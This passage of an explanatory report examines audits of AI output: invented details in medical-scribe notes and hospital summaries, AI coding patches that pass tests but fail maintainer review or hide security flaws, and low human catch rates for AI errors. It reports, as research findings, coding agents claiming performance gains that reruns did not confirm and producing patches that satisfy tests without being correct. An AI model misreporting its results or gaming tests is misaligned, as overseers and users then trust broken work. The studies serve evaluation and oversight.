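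The ulcer is harder to judge. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers and stops the ibuprofen, so she probably suspects one, but she never says so. Asgari and colleagues count a cause without explicit support as a hallucination, so the same line would be an error in their audit but a sound inference in this one. The referral is harder still, because the doctor may never have considered it. It may be appropriate, but a later reader will assume she decided on it.

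Comparing the note with the transcript can't settle these cases, because only the doctor knows whether she had an ulcer or a referral in mind. Another clinician can judge an inference medically reasonable without knowing whether the doctor made it. Australia's medical regulator makes a similar distinction, treating a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician didn't state.

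Allowing inference can also let invented details through. The sample note in *Beyond Literal Summarization* gives the patient's age as 54 and describes a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which usually means a pack a day for 15 years. In the conversation, the patient says he smoked for about 15 years, but nobody mentions his age or how much he smoked.

Vachhani and colleagues treat the similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% as evidence that the second rule works. But the model and the annotators could have flagged different claims at similar rates, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed on individual claims. The researchers also work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and would benefit from the more generous rule. The 35% figure is certainly too high as a measure of invention. The 9% figure is more plausible, but it leaves out additions that a doctor would want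 to know about before signing.

### Summaries of hospital records

A scribe works from one conversation, but a tool that summarises a hospital stay may have to select from hundreds of notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a seven-hospital evaluation by Bodanki and colleagues of IP Insights, a tool built into Epic's patient-record software. The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each summary.

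The figure alone isn't evidence of error, although Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking. Hospital notes repeat one another heavily, and a doctor summarising a stay wouldn't give every note equal weight either. Someone would have to read the other 94% to find out whether the tool missed something important.

Bodanki and colleagues built an automated detector that split each summary into small factual claims and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 validation claims, disagreeing on nine. If all nine were false alarms and the same pattern held for the other summaries, the true error rate would be nearer 9%. If they were missed errors instead, the true rate would be higher than 11.79%. The validation claims came from only five summaries, so these estimates are imprecise.

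The tool also gave different answers to the same request. The researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 38% of the pairs matched in meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate if they select different facts, but a doctor who reads one won't know what the other would have included.

A smaller pilot at Stanford found far fewer hallucinations. Eleven hospital doctors used a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 25% of the summaries had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations, but 88% had no potential for harm.

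The Stanford system may well be better, but the gap between a hallucination in 2% of summaries and seven flagged claims in the average summary is too large to attribute safely to the tools alone. Differences in who reviewed the summaries and what they looked for could explain part of it. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The automated reviewer may have raised false alarms, the clinicians may have missed errors, or both.

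### Notes written by doctors

Doctors also leave things out and get things wrong, so an error rate for AI notes means little without a human baseline. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), one of the more careful comparisons, covered 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, each summarized once by a physician and once by a language model. Twenty-two senior doctors reviewed the summaries without knowing which were which, with two reviewers per summary.

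The reviewers rated the two kinds of summary equally good overall and had no preference between them. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain hallucinations. In a passage quoted by the magazine Healthcare Innovation, the researchers suggest one reason is that a physician may learn something new while writing the summary and include it, although no earlier note mentions it. The reviewers would mark this as a hallucination even if it was true. Physicians probably invent less than this comparison suggests because, unlike the model, they were with the patient.

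*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared physicians with newer models on ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning.

| Errors per record | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Fabrications | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |

The models left out more than twice as much as the physicians did but fabricated about as often. The differences in fabrication are small enough that they could be due to chance.

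A Dutch hospital found much the same with a tool built into its record system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The AI summaries were less complete, about as correct, and more concise, and the total scores didn't differ. But both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in only 85.3%, and they rejected nine of the AI summaries. Average scores can therefore be equal even when there are a few summaries a doctor wouldn't want to use.

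These three studies and the clinicians' notes in Asgari and colleagues' experiment all suggest that AI omits more than doctors do without inventing more. The Dutch result suggests that brevity is one reason for the omissions, since a shorter summary usually has to leave something out. Fox and colleagues cite two comparisons that don't fit this pattern. A scribe vendor's own study found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a test of 11 AI scribes against 18 human note-takers, 30 raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality.

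All these comparisons are between a finished human document and an unedited AI draft. In practice, a doctor is supposed to correct the draft first, and these comparisons don't measure how many errors doctors notice when they do. Omissions are also harder to correct than false sentences, because the doctor can see a false sentence but has to remember what is missing, often at the end of a long shift.

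### Drug names and doses compared with history and plan

The audits don't support the idea that AI is more reliable on the structured parts of a clinical note, such as the drug, dose and allergy fields, than on the narrative parts, such as the patient's history and the plan.

The two largest groups of errors that Fox and colleagues found concern fixed fields. Errors in allergies and medication accounted for 111 of the 618 findings, and invented names and sexes for 93. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Another note recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

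Scribes in everyday use make similar mistakes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, has warned about scribes confusing drugs with similar names. In another case, a scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient's record listed nerve damage when the test had found none. The watchdog collected these cases from patients and others who had noticed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

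Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, come closest to measuring fixed fields directly. Their scribe used video as well as sound to record simulated conversations about patients' medicines. Of 2,160 data points, 46 were wrong, or about 2%. Ten were omissions, and the other 36 were wrong entries:

| Part of the record | Wrong entries |
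|---|---|
| Patient details (nine were dates of birth) | 11 |
| Drug name | 8 |
| Strength and form | 8 |
| Clinical notes | 5 |
| Dosing directions | 2 |
| Reason for taking the drug | 2 |

That is no better than the 1.47% of sentences with hallucinations in Asgari and colleagues' audit, although the tools and units differ too much for a close comparison. The free-text clinical notes had fewer wrong entries than the drug names, but we can't tell which was less reliable without knowing how many entries of each kind there were.

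The data don't show that fixed fields are worse either. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan, which is largely narrative, but they report each section's share of all errors, not its error rate, and a long plan has more room for mistakes. The totals from Fox and colleagues are also biased towards errors in fixed fields. Their panel upheld 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of cases where a note seemed to record a planned action as already done. Reviewers can usually find an innocent reading of a phrase such as "ECG arranged", which is harder to do for a wrong dose.

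The expected pattern probably fails because a scribe fills the note's fixed fields from speech. The Tarnbeck template copied its figures from a table, but a scribe has to recognize "Cetraben" over a bad microphone, or work out that two 500 mg tablets make a dose of 1,000 mg, before it can fill in the field. By the definitions used for the earnings stories, that is still an open-ended task, even though the result looks structured.

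Software can still check a fixed field if the correct value is recorded elsewhere. For example, it can flag a note that says cetirizine when the doctor's prescription says Cetraben.

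## Code audits: passing tests and passing human review

A request to fix a bug can be loosely worded, but a programmer can run the resulting code. Most large software projects keep tests, short programs that give the code an input and compare the output with an expected value. An automated grader can run these tests on a patch (a proposed change to the code).

### What the tests check

Suppose a newsroom reports the fault in the Tarnbeck template: "When a company goes from a loss to a profit, the story says profit is down 400%. It should say 'after a loss of' and give last year's figure." A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit and run code by itself, adds these lines:

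```
if last_year < 0:
    return "a profit of " + money(this_year) + ", after a loss of " + money(last_year)
```

The `money` function prints amounts without a minus sign because the template describes losses in words. The developers have two tests, one for the reported case and one for a company that made a profit in both years.

| Last year | This year | Story before the patch | Story after the patch | Test |
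|---|---|---|---|---|
| £7.0 million profit | £6.3 million profit | "a profit of £6.3 million, down 10%" | The same | Passes |
| £2.1 million loss | £6.3 million profit | "a profit of £6.3 million, down 400%" | "a profit of £6.3 million, after a loss of £2.1 million" | Passes |
| £2.1 million loss | £3.0 million loss | "a loss of £3.0 million, up 43%" | "a profit of £3.0 million, after a loss of £2.1 million" | None |

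The patch fixes the reported fault and passes both tests. But it checks only last year's result, so the template now reports a profit for every company that lost money in both years. It got those stories right before the patch. A test with losses in both years would have exposed the mistake.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies that judge or test patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests, and "correct" only if the patched software does what it is supposed to do in every situation it has to handle. The Tarnbeck patch is plausible but incorrect.

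The software-repair benchmark SWE-bench is built from the history of open-source projects. Each task consists of a real bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug. The grader runs the tests that the developers added with their own fix, which the model hasn't seen, and some older tests that should still pass. This reduces a request with many acceptable answers to a set of pass-or-fail checks. The grader can't detect a fault that no test covers, and it doesn't measure whether other programmers could read or maintain the code.

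### METR's blinded review

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches were for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for unfair tests. The automated grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31.

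The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

The projects had already added all 47 human patches to their code, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the rejections as noise in human judgement and divides each model's score by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

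On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the grader's scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages in the first row of this table follow from these two gaps.

| Patches | Passed the grader | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, as a share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, average of five models (calculated) | 58% of issues | 23% of issues | 39% |
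| Original human patches | 100% | 68% | 68% |

According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. By these calculated figures, the share is 61% before the adjustment and 42% after.

The gap's standard error is too small because METR didn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these were already part of their projects, and that would have inflated the gap. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier for the AI patches. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

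METR lists other limitations of the study. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

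### Faults in behaviour and faults in style

A maintainer could reject a patch because it didn't fix the reported problem, because it broke other code, or because it was poorly written. If the patch has passed its tests, failing to fix the problem is a silent error, and so is breaking other code, as with the false profits in the Tarnbeck example. Poorly written code is not a silent error, because the program still does what the user asked.

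*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch whose only fault is style. The task was to write one function that prints every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would split in two. Under the grading criteria, this is a reason to reject the patch.

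METR's 24 points therefore measure how often a patch isn't ready to merge, and patches are unready more often than they are wrong. The mix of reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in the patches that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

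METR's *Research Update*, a pilot from August 2025, shows that a patch can pass its tests and still have several faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Of the four that had passed, one had a core fault, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do an average task from scratch. Four patches are too few to give a reliable rate.

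Projects accept AI-written changes more often in everyday use than METR's figures suggest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merge 84% of the changes submitted by Claude, 74% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those by Cognition's Devin. But a person can choose which changes to submit and revise them before the project accepts them. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones when both had passed automated checks.

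Human reviewers sometimes merge patches that contain silent errors. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied patches that agents claimed would make software faster. In one, Devin reported cutting a calculation from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged it about an hour later, and nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement. The researchers reran 30 merged patches of this kind. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample included only patches that changed a test, so it may not represent all merged work.

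### Tests that accept wrong patches or reject right ones

Researchers can look for faults that tests miss by running two patches on the same new inputs and comparing the results. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wu, Feng and colleagues compared the developers' patches with 877 AI patches from three systems, all of which had passed the grader of SWE-bench Verified. When they ran all the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, 68 of the AI patches failed. The comparison on new inputs flagged 260 that behaved differently from the developers' version.

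A difference in behavior isn't always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. A vague bug report may not specify what the software should do with an unusual input, and the developers' patch may handle that input in a particular way by accident. Over a third of the patches that were certainly wrong contained faulty changes that weren't needed for the fix.

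*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests. It first added tests for code that the old ones never ran, then generated wrong patches that still passed and wrote tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

*SWE-ABS* describes the developers' tests as "necessary but insufficient", meaning that every correct patch passes them but some wrong ones do too. However, such tests can also reject correct patches. If the newsroom's bug report hadn't specified the words "after a loss of", the Tarnbeck test would have wrongly rejected a patch that used the equally good "compared with a loss of". Some of the tests added in *SWE-ABS* had this problem too. Before the main experiment, the team found that new tests for 53 of the 500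 tasks depended on details of the developers' patch, and it revised or removed them.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of its tests reject correct solutions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had such tests, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark).

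This result is also relevant to METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. METR checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where the grader had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from tasks it chose because models struggled with them, and a flawed test doesn't mean that a given model's patch was right. Still, if the grader failed some good patches, METR's estimate of the gap would be too large. Even if every model had written a valid patch for all of those flawed tasks, and maintainers had accepted them at the adjusted rate of 58%, the gap would shrink by only about 10 points.

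OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, some requests omit a requirement that the tests enforce, and some tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI investigators did so in 4.1%.

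VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a comparison by the company Datacurve on a sample of 30 tasks. SWE-bench Pro's grader accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for Datacurve's own benchmark. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and a language model decided which patches were correct. Still, the figures suggest that careful test-writing can remove much of the grading error.

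### Security flaws in working code

Ordinary tests check that software does what its users want, but they can miss security flaws that let an attacker make it do something else. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) graded function and security separately. For each of 150 known vulnerabilities, they removed the affected code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks. Six agents had to rewrite the missing code from a description of only what it should do. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

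In one task, the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. The task description required it to parse each file but didn't specify how. Kimi-K3 used the standard loader, which lets an uploaded file create almost any object inside the program, a well-known way for attackers to run their own code. The model also wrote 33 checks, all of which passed. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safe loader and passed both sets.

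Claude Fable 5 did best overall, but only 25.1% of its solutions both worked and resisted attack. The researchers reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
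| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The reminder nearly doubled the share of secure solutions from GPT-5.6-Sol but had little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So some of the flaws arose because the original request didn't mention security, but every model still failed more than half of the tasks.

The agents did best where the protection is a local check that careful programmers include anyway. Across the six models, 34% of solutions to memory-safety tasks worked and were secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks where the program must avoid revealing private information. Someone has to decide which information is private, because neither the task description nor the surrounding code specifies it. That decision is open-ended, in the sense used for earnings calls, even when the rest of the task can be checked by rule.

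Two earlier benchmarks showed gaps of a similar size. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), over 70% of the working code that agents wrote had exploitable flaws. The best agent in *SecureVibeBench* (2025) produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++. The tasks differ too much for the results to show whether newer models are safer.

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary software. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* consists of places where an earlier version of the code was vulnerable, so its tasks are ones that programmers are likely to get wrong. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that security benchmarks usually have no matched human code for comparison. Scans of everyday code find lower rates. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files marked as AI-written on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found a detectable weakness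 in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). But a scanner finds only the patterns it has rules for, so it could easily miss a program that reveals the wrong person's records.

The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also has a possible conflict of interest. Many of its researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests. Qwen3.8-Max finished in the middle of the six models, so it doesn't seem to have benefited much.

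### Whether the gap has narrowed

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blinded review with models from the second half of 2026. METR's results are weak evidence that the gap was widening, since the grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

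*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) compared three generations of Claude on 112 security repairs. It used a narrow test, which checked whether a known attack still worked, and a fuller test, which the developers had written for their own fix. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the narrow test on 90.2% of repairs and the fuller test on 60.7%, a gap of 29.5 percentage points. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.0 was 33.9 points, but the difference between the models' gaps amounts to five patches and could be due to chance. Some patches that failed the developers' test may have been valid alternative fixes.

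FrontierCode is closer to human review because maintainers of the projects wrote its grading criteria. Lu and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that would stop a merge, including some about style. The scores combine tests and review, so they don't measure the gap between them. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells Devin. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

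The newest direct evidence is therefore about security. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 67% of the solutions from Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026, worked but were vulnerable. Models released since then may do better, and the effect of the one-sentence reminder suggests that part of the gap between working code and secure code would be easy to close.

### Fuller tests and formal specifications

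Adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass. A new test can reject a correct patch if the test itself is wrong, which is why *SWE-ABS* had to revise so many of its own tests. More tests can't resolve cases like the 51 flagged patches that the human inspectors left undecided, because somebody first has to choose what the software should do.

Tests written by a model have another weakness, because the model may misread the request in the same way in both the code and the tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which patches had to pass AI-written tests before facing the benchmark's hidden ones. Of the patches that passed the AI-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden ones. After the models revised their code to pass more of the AI-written tests, more patches passed both sets. But the failure rates also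 rose, to 25% and 36%, so passing the AI-written tests had become a slightly less reliable sign that a patch would pass the hidden ones.

A formal specification covers more cases than a list of examples. A contract, for instance, states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code then guarantees. For the Tarnbeck template, a contract could require the wording to begin with "a profit" whenever this year's result is above zero and with "a loss" whenever it is below zero. This rule covers every company, so a tool that searches for violations would soon find the false profits. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a study that used such a tool, Pex, to assess patches. The programs in the study were small and already had contracts, which most large projects don't. A limited search can also miss a violation, and the contract itself can be wrong, just as a Lean theorem can differ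 from the one in the paper.

Even stating one missing requirement in plain English can be difficult. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to audit 2,265 programming tasks. When the tests enforced a requirement that the request didn't mention, the researchers tried to add it to the request without revealing the solution. They accepted a repair only if two models found no leak and the task then passed a full repeat of the audit. Of 588 attempts, 184 succeeded.

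## Experiments on how many AI errors human reviewers catch

When automatic checks miss an AI error, the last person who can catch it is usually a doctor, editor or programmer who reads the output before anyone uses it. Researchers have measured catch rates from about 25% to over 80%. In one hospital trial, the same group of doctors had catch rates near both extremes, depending on the kind of error.

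### Complacency and rare errors

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a system less closely after it has worked well for a while. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about this. One described checking a tool's work at first, then leaving the tool alone once it was clearly doing well.

Experiments on visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as knives in luggage X-rays, when few of the images contain one. They give up sooner on each image and need stronger evidence before they report anything. The effect could be larger or smaller for text, since comparing a summary with a transcript is a different task from scanning an image.

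Both tendencies matter because a user sees only the errors that get past the reviewer:

errors that reach the user = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rates in this table are invented to show what could happen if reviewers relaxed as a system improved.

| Documents with an error | Catch rate | Errors that reach the user | Errors found per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.0% | 90 |
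| 5% | 70% | 1.5% | 35 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 3 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |

The system in the third row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the first row, but users see only 30% fewer. The second system makes half as many errors as the first, yet users see more of them. Reviewers might relax because they find errors less often, as shown in the last column. They find one in about every 11 documents with the first system and one in every 333 with the third.

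### Doctors who check AI drafts

In a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors to review 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained planted errors. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one did not flag urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

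Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on 20 doctors who reviewed AI drafts of patient portal messages containing four errors. At most 35% of the doctors caught any given error. Five caught the one involving ketoacidosis, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

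Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, at least four other doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in, and a hospital that counted edits would have recorded them as careful reviewers.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. The experiment can't test this explanation because every doctor saw the same share of faulty drafts. Faulty drafts also weren't rare, at four in 18. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even if they had written the reply themselves.

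Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes on its own. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that randomly assigned 153 patients to receive discharge papers either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis included 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them.

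The model had added 22 statements that the record didn't support, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only six (27%). Both rates are rough, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Yesil thinks doctors notice an extra claim but skim over a plausible expansion. For example, "PE" can stand for pulmonary embolism or physical examination, and either phrase looks normal in a discharge summary.

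The doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors (55%), but neither kind of error was caught at close to that rate. The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records to be seriously consequential.

Reviewers can do much better when a draft is full of obvious mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, an 88% reduction. Errors in those notes were common, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so the reviewers had an advantage over someone reading a language model's fluent draft.

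A pilot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, used AI summaries of 100 hospital admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries than in the physicians'. The lower editing rate is therefore more likely to reflect careless reading than better AI drafts.

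Clinicians also filter errors by rejecting drafts altogether. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on drafts for 1,570 messages. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for easy messages, for which drafts would contain fewer errors anyway. Some subtle faults, such as a failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but by at most 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts.

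### Programmers who check AI code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study of AI and careless checking. It compared 33 people who used an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model with 14 who worked without one. Most participants were students. On four of five programming tasks, the group with the assistant wrote secure code less often.

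One task was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. In the AI group, 36% of the solutions were open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command where a name should go. Only one person in the group without AI made that mistake. Yet on every task, the AI group was on average more confident that its code was secure.

The evidence for the security difference is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers who used AI to write C code produced only 10% more security bugs. Codex was far weaker than current models. Neither experiment measured what share of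 the AI's errors programmers caught, because both compared finished programs.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured the catch rate directly in 2026. They gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

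In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Nearly everyone checked more than the minimum. The researchers traced each of the 43 failures to the point where the checking went wrong.

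| What the programmer did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that revealed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

Counting the last row as catches would raise the rate to 45%. The two rows above it are the most troubling for anyone who relies on reviewers to be diligent, because those ten programmers had thought about what could go wrong and tested for it.

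Programmers' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better predictor. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to check an agent's code just by using agents often.

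The catch rate also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so a different choice of defects could have made the overall rate of 39% much higher or lower. Choosing four different errors could likewise have changed Biro and colleagues' result substantially.

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with news editors. The failed reviews at the Los Angeles Times and the Sacramento Bee show that editors miss errors too, but not how often.

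### Whether better AI makes reviewers less careful

Errors were common in both main experiments. Four of the 18 patient messages and two-thirds of the programming tasks contained planted errors. Rarity therefore can't explain the low catch rates, and reviewers might catch an even smaller share of errors from a system that seldom fails.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua offers a theory of why reviewers can make more mistakes with a better AI. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a reviewer, and a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort that reduces this value to 0.9. A reviewer who is 85% sure that the AI is right will check, and will make no mistakes. If a better AI leaves the reviewer 95% sure, accepting its answer is worth 0.95, so the reviewer skips the check and is wrong 5% of the time. The errors disappear again only as the AI approaches perfection.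 Skipping the check is sensible for the reviewer, but an employer or patient harmed by the mistakes is worse off.

Dell'Acqua tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters got no AI help. The others got AI recommendations that were 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, and they knew which. The first 12 applications were practice, and the other 32 counted.

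Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75%-accurate AI, and followed its advice more often. They also did slightly worse, but the difference was statistically significant only on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The effect came from more experienced recruiters, who did better than novices with the 75%-accurate AI but worse with the more accurate AIs.

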